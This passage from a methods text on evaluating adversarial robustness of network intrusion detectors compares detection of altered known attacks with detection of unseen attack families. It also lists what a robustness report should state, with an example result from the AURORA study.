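The AURORA study doesn't include FGSM or JSMA. Both need gradients, which CatBoost doesn't provide, and neither was run on a substitute network. The study shows that one realistic attack can be much faster than two slow searches that use only the model's predicted labels. It doesn't compare dense with sparse attacks or measure how much computation JSMA's selectivity adds. Other researchers also need to repeat the study, because Vitorino and colleagues designed A2PM and two of them co-wrote the AURORA paper.

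### Robustness to known attacks and detection of new ones

Even an exact score covers only altered versions of the test inputs. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones, but this didn't work when checked against whole families of attacks held back from training. The table compares detection under the strongest attack at the main limit with average detection of those held-back families. Every detector used a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 1% of benign traffic.

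| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost are equally robust, yet the forest detects almost twice the share of unseen attacks. The robustness scores correctly rank the tree models above the neural networks but don't show which model is better within either pair.

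A single run can also be misleading. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, although the five runs differed only in their random samples and starting weights.

### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a robustness score only if the report gives the following:

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, knowledge and controllable features | They determine which inputs belong in V |
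| The norm, the size limit and the scale of the features | A success rate at one limit may not hold at another |
| The rules enforced, the rules left out, and whether the attack used them during the search | Repair or filtering after the search can hide realistic errors |
| The share of successes that passed each check | It shows how much of the result depends on impossible inputs |
| The attacks, their code versions and all settings | Two versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength |
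| The queries allowed per input and the results of the stopping checks | They show whether a longer search might lower the score |
| The method of combining attacks | An average rewards failed attacks, while the worst result per input does not |
| The number and mix of test inputs, and the spread over repeated runs | Small or unusual samples can change the score |
| Accuracy and false alarms on unaltered data | A detector that flags everything has perfect robust accuracy on malicious records |
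| Whether the score is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither | It determines which conclusions the score supports |

Cinà and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy over a range of size limits. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and trained models so others can look for errors the original attacks missed.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) is a good example of how to report an attack's constraints. Its attack moves malicious flows towards the average benign flow under four constraints: no negative values, whole numbers of packets and bytes, no more retransmitted bytes than total bytes, and no changes to the protocol or other categories. The paper states that these constraints don't guarantee that an attacker could produce the resulting flow. It also tests benign traffic to measure false alarms.

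For AURORA's detector, the main result could read: "A2PM caused the detector to label 623 of 737 previously detected attack records as benign, using values and combinations recorded for each class of traffic. The detector therefore catches at most 15.5% of such records under attack. We did not generate the corresponding traffic or check that the attacks would still work."
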